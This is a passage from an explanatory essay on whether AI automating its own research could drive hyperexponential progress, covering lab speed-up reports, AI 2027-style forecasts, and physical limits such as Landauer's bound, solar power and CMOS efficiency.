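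- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- More labour increases total research effort. He thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strictest views of the computing bottleneck, but a bottleneck could still appear later.
- More research effort makes AI better. He has raised his estimate of this link only slightly.

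Davidson and Tadepalli disagree most clearly about the second link. With σ = 0.5, increasing labour alone can never more than double total effort, so a large speed-up from labour alone would be strong evidence against a value that low. Davidson assumes that only labour has sped up. If Anthropic also expanded its research computing power, the doubling is much weaker evidence that labour can replace chips.

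Davidson adds that even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, automating AI research would make it two to three times as fast.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

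This was true even though the lab's engineers used AI heavily. The News International, citing the company's safety report on the model, reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

GovAI reports a similar increase at Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI therefore writes most of the code at both companies, but only one has reported a large acceleration. The share of code is evidently a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. The amount of human attention each change needs is probably more informative, though the two companies measure it differently.

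In an interview a month later, the company's chief, Kavukcuoglu, gave AI part of the credit for the lab's recent progress. His remark can be consistent with the October report, because in Jones's model a lab needs more and more research labour just to keep a steady pace. AI could therefore be doing a great deal of useful work while the growth rate stays the same. AI's help may also have become much more valuable within a few weeks, but an interview is weaker evidence of that than a change in the index would be.

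The difference from Anthropic might come from how the companies use AI, how good their systems are at research, or how they build their indices. METR hasn't published a comparable assessment of Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell which. A doubling at one company doesn't mean that AI progress in general has doubled, as METR's lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers also suggests.

### AI 2027 and its successors

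*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known forecast that relies on this feedback. In their scenario, an American company automates programming in early 2027, uses the AI programmers to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the scenario included two kinds of acceleration. The first was the superexponential curve for time horizons, which would apply even if AI contributed nothing to research. They argued that later doublings should be easier because very long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for fairly long tasks. The second was a research speed-up from AI that grew as AI approached the level of a superhuman programmer.

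Another of titotal's objections was that the arguments for the curve's shape were weak. When titotal ran the model backwards, combining the curve with the research speed-up also produced a poor match to earlier time horizons. If time horizons had already been accelerating because AI was helping with research, adding the two effects would count some of the acceleration twice. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which moved its forecast later.

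In December 2025 the group replaced it with the *AI Futures Model*. The old model relied on one curve, while the new one simulates AI's coding ability and "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running. Both contribute to software progress, with diminishing returns. The new model predicted full automation of programming about three years later than the old one, mainly because its estimate of the gains from partly automated research was smaller.

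Those gains were larger than it had forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, counting 80% of a 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, as AI's contribution. They put this five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

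The forecasters then shortened their timelines a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

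Several of their calculations don't assume further acceleration:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

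Only the last method models how automation changes the pace of progress. The others reach 2027 or 2028 by continuing recent trends, so an early date for automated research doesn't require hyperexponential growth, though what happens after that date depends on it.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most use data from Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration, the speed-up of 1.7 becomes less than 1.45. The forecasters also found that adding the requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026 made the filtered model's predictions later, because simulations that had reached 1.7 by November were often growing faster than that.

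Filtering can also mislead when reality falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, because the simulations that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. For example, a simulation might reach 1.7 because its AI has excellent research taste, when the real cause was better use of experiments, and the two would lead to different growth afterwards. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations for the model's failure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion about which was right.

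## What physics allows

Physics limits the capacity of any computer, whoever or whatever designs it. These limits rule out endless growth, but some are so high that capacity could multiply by a billion trillion before reaching them. A growth curve that must eventually fail can therefore still fit the data for a long time.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

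E = k_B T ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so the information in an erased bit must move elsewhere in the system. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it increases the entropy of the surroundings, which requires heat to flow into them.

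Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules, or 1.7 billion times that minimum.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, but an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, which lose no information. For example, a Toffoli gate has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and the gate loses no information because it also outputs those two inputs.

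In principle, then, a computer can draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards, with no minimum loss. Engineers have built circuits that save considerable energy this way. However, even a reversible computer must erase its errors, and Landauer's minimum applies to each erroneous bit. Ho and colleagues add that reversible designs are very hard to implement with today's chip technology.

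Cooling also lowers the minimum energy needed for an erasure, which at 3 K is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. But a computer in space can lose heat only by radiation, and the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At the minimum energy per erasure, a computer at 3 K would therefore need a million times the radiator area of one at 300 K to perform as many erasures per second.

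### Limits on speed and storage

Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the first. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/(πħ)

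operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for every joule. E is the energy that the computer contains, not the energy it uses up, so reversible computers face this limit too. Adding processors doesn't help. If a designer divides the energy among a thousand processors, each can run only a thousandth as fast.

The Bekenstein bound limits storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

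2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre, Sandberg puts the bound at around 10^43 bits. Only black holes reach it.

Lloyd calculated what these laws allow for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so the speed limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated the storage limit at about 2 × 10^31 bits, from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy. The Bekenstein bound for a sphere of that size is about 75 billion times higher, so the bound is a loose guide for anything less dense than a black hole.

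Reaching Lloyd's limits would mean turning the whole kilogram into radiation at more than 500 million degrees and controlling it precisely enough to compute. The machine would also overheat if it made more than one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would pass through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second without turning into a fireball, but input and output would be slow. Reading a memory of 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

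The computers of 2000 were about 40 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would close that gap in 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely to last that long. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the gap would close in 20 years.

### The speed of light and the expanding universe

A civilisation that spreads into space can't expand faster than light, so after a time t it controls at most a sphere of volume 4πc³t³/3. As Sandberg points out, its resources can grow no faster than the cube of time. Cubic growth is the power law with a returns exponent of 2/3, and each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. After expanding for 1,000 years, the civilisation would need another 260 to double its territory.

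Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, enough for energy use to double 37 or 38 more times than the Sun alone allows. If a doubling took seven months, a civilisation would need the whole galaxy's output within 22 years of using up the Sun's, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Other stars would therefore prolong exponential growth in energy use very little, and hyperexponential growth even less.

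The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a further limit, because galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach forever. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) imagined a shell of self-replicating machines that moves outwards at almost the speed of light, converts matter into radiation and beams the energy back. The machines could deliver at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for the energy to return, and the expansion would weaken the radiation by another factor of eight on average.

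The accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation at a temperature of about 3 × 10^−30 K. Keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy, so Krauss and Starkman used this temperature in Landauer's formula. They found that a civilisation could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the entire future, and concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years.

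Their figure of 600 years matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. The world's AI chips can perform roughly 10^23 operations per second today. If we start from that capacity and count one bit per operation, the limit would be about 450 years away at the same pace, or about 175 years away if capacity doubled every seven months.

The calculation assumes that the density of dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant and that computing uses up energy. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman had called almost dissipationless computation the "only remaining hope" for life that goes on forever.

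### How many doublings the Sun could support

For forecasts about this century, the Sun's output is a more useful ceiling. A rough calculation shows how far away it is.

Liang's article implies a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents, which may have been too high for July 2026 but is reasonable for December. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, January's 15 million would grow to about 45 million by December. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 44 million of them can perform about 9 × 10^22 per second.

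The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Divided by Landauer's minimum at room temperature, that pays for 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. (Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform about 4,000 times as many logical operations, which shows how much more restrictive the cost of erasing is than the quantum speed limit.)

The number of operations the Sun could power depends on how many erasures each one needs. Ho and colleagues think an ideal chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. An 8-bit multiplication needs about four times as many, or 120 to 12,000. If each switch erases one bit, 1,000 erasures per operation is a reasonable middle value. The Sun could then power 1.3 × 10^44 operations per second, which is about 1.5 × 10^21 times today's capacity, or 70 doublings.

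| Erasures per operation | Doublings to the ceiling | Time if every doubling takes 7 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 73 | 43 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,000 | 70 | 41 years | 5.8 years |
| 12,000 | 67 | 39 years | 5.8 years |

The last column hardly changes because the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 70 months and passes every distant limit shortly before then. With 1,000 erasures per operation, it reaches the Sun's limit about 32 hours before becoming infinite. If the true limit were a thousand times lower, the accelerating curve would reach it less than three days earlier, compared with almost six years earlier for exponential growth.

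The result is more sensitive to the first doubling time. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that newly added capacity is growing more slowly than total capacity. If the total slowed to the same pace, exponential growth would reach the ceiling in 53 years, while the accelerating curve would reach it in 7.5 years.

The accelerating curve requires implausibly fast construction near the end. Its first 35 doublings take 5.7 years, and the next 35 take 52 days. To radiate the Sun's entire output at room temperature, the computers would need as much surface area as a sphere around the Sun that reaches beyond the orbit of Mars. Light takes almost half an hour to cross such a sphere, and the last doubling would take less than four hours. Something would surely slow the growth long before that, but Landauer's limit doesn't indicate what or when.

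The ceiling depends on its assumptions. Reversible computers could exceed it, and so could a civilisation that burned the giant planets' hydrogen faster than the Sun burns its own.

### How much more efficient chips can get

Of the 70 doublings, about 17 would come from using less energy per operation and the other 53 from using more energy. Today's chip technology can't provide all 17.

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips, the kind in nearly all computers, could become. They added up the two main uses of energy:

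energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy Q to switch a transistor, multiplied by the number N of transistors that switch. Q has to be well above Landauer's minimum, because random heat would otherwise flip bits. The second term is the energy to charge the wires between transistors, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. N appears in both terms because they assumed at least one wire per transistor.

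As transistors shrink, they take less energy to switch, but the energy needed to send a signal along a wire is harder to reduce because the wire's capacitance per metre hardly changes. It stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Lowering the voltage saves energy, but below some point the difference between "on" and "off" becomes too small for reliable logic.

Ho and colleagues ran the calculation many times with values drawn from a plausible range for each quantity. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, which is between seven and eight doublings. One standard deviation in either direction gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times. The limit doesn't apply to reversible, analogue or optical computing, or to designs that combine memory and logic.

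At the largest AI sites, computation per watt has recently doubled about every two years. At that pace, it would reach the ceiling, a 200-fold improvement, in 15 years. Hyperexponential growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before would reach it in 11 years, only about four years sooner, because the ceiling is so close.

The limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computing a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used only about $3,000 worth of electricity. But even if chips became free, users would still have to pay for power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the best efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect, a dollar would buy about 10^22 16-bit operations. That is only about 2,000 times as many as a dollar bought with an H100 run for five years. Performance per dollar could not improve beyond that without cheaper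 electricity or a different kind of chip.

### Electricity, heat and factories

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If today's 44 million H100-equivalents each need 700 watts, as an actual H100 does, they use about 30 gigawatts. The next table shows how many times this power use could double before reaching various limits.

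| Source of power | Watts | Doublings from 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world generates today | 3.5 × 10^12 | 7 |
| 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 15 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 22 |
| The total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 53 |

Growth at the recent pace would soon reach the first limit. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If it kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need as much electricity before the end of 2032 as the whole world generates now.

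Power companies can build more plants, but probably not at that speed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, which found that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Even at the upper figure, their share would grow by only about 22% a year. The same page cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

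If electricity generation stayed at today's level, AI could use all of it, and CMOS chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate, computing capacity could double only 14 or 15 more times. That would take about eight and a half years with a constant doubling time of seven months, or about four and a half years if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Growth at either pace would require new energy supplies or a new kind of chip within a decade.

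Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An H100 produces up to 700 watts from a chip of about eight square centimetres, so cooling is already a serious engineering problem. Waste heat could eventually affect the climate too. If computers released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet would have to warm by roughly 0.6°C to radiate it away, before counting feedbacks. This applies to computers powered by nuclear energy or by energy beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the ground. Moving the computers into space would avoid both limits.

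The cost of chip factories is another possible limit. Nagy and colleagues quote Steve Jurvetson's warning from 2004 that this cost was doubling every three years, a pattern known as Moore's second law. A leading factory cost roughly $3 billion at the time. If the pattern had continued, one would now cost almost $500 billion, but new factories cost a few tens of billions. The cost of a factory also has to be compared with its output, since a factory that costs twice as much and makes four times as much computing power halves the factory cost per unit of computing power. Rising costs matter most when so few companies can afford to build a factory that progress depends on one or two investment decisions.

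### The argument from a finite world

Many critics argue that runaway growth is impossible because the world is finite. In a 2006 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts. In his Princeton CITP post, Felten also rejects a literal singularity. Modis expects technology to level off along a logistic curve. Growth theorists such as Hakenes and Irmen rule out infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg observes that published models usually use equations that avoid explosive growth.

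A computer with finite energy can perform only finitely many operations per second, and because nothing travels faster than light, only finite resources can be reached by any given date. Computing capacity therefore cannot follow a hyperbola all the way to its singularity, where the curve becomes infinite. In the long run, it cannot keep growing exponentially either.

But this argument doesn't show how long the growth can last. It would have been just as valid in 1950, when computers had many doublings ahead of them. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the PalmPilot, has said that self-improving computers would end up in the same place as other computers and "just get there a bit faster". Forecasters want to know how much faster. In the calculation for the Sun, faster growth cut the time from 41 years to less than six.

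As Sandberg replied to the growth theorists, a model can be useful without holding for all time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes how long a model fits from how far capacity grows in that time. A hyperbola will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level of capacity. If it fits for only six years and capacity grows a trillionfold in that time, it has been very successful. Ord would judge it by whether it predicts that growth better than equally simple curves and explains why growth was so fast.

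This reply shows that a long hyperexponential phase is compatible with finite resources, but it gives no evidence that such a phase will happen. Someone who predicts a singularity in 2032 and accepts that the curve will fail "at some point" still has to explain why it won't fail earlier, for example in 2028.

### How a hyperbola turns into an S-curve

A small change to the power law with r = 2 gives it a ceiling:

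dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

Here K is the highest level that A can reach. While A is far below K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly hyperbolic. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The table compares this curve with the ordinary hyperbola. Both start at 1 with k = 0.1 a year, and the ceiling K is 1,000.

| Level reached | Years without a ceiling | Years with the ceiling | Growth per day with the ceiling |
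|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.02 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.95 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 9.98 | 10.05 | 6.8% |
| 900 | 9.99 | 10.08 | 2.5% |
| 990 | 9.99 | 10.10 | 0.27% |

The hyperbola becomes infinite after exactly ten years, while the other curve bends and levels off. Its percentage growth rate is kA(1 − A/K), which rises until A is half the ceiling K, one doubling away from it, and then falls. The two curves reach a level of 100 only 17 days apart, after almost ten years. At that point, a forecaster could detect the ceiling only by measuring the growth rate accurately enough to see that it was 10% below the hyperbola's at the same level.

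The percentage growth rate of an ordinary logistic curve, by contrast, is k(1 − A/K), which falls from the beginning. If doubling times clearly get shorter over a long period, that is evidence against a simple logistic curve like the one Modis favours, but not against a ceiling, which could still be only a few doublings away.

Finite resources don't always produce a smooth plateau. The outcome depends on which limit comes first. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population and technology grow hyperbolically while using up a nonrenewable resource. If the resource runs out first, population levels off and then probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth becomes double exponential.

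Other limits may apply long before the physical ones. Ord lists several, including those of silicon chips, neural networks as a type of algorithm, and the available training data. Self-improvement might also stall early if the first AI system in the chain has some weakness that its successors inherit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

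Physical limits on computing capacity apply only indirectly to effective compute, which also grows as algorithms improve. That improvement can't continue forever, because a training run that takes 10^26 operations today can't be reduced below one operation. But nobody has derived a realistic minimum, so the limit on algorithmic improvement is much less certain than the limit on hardware.
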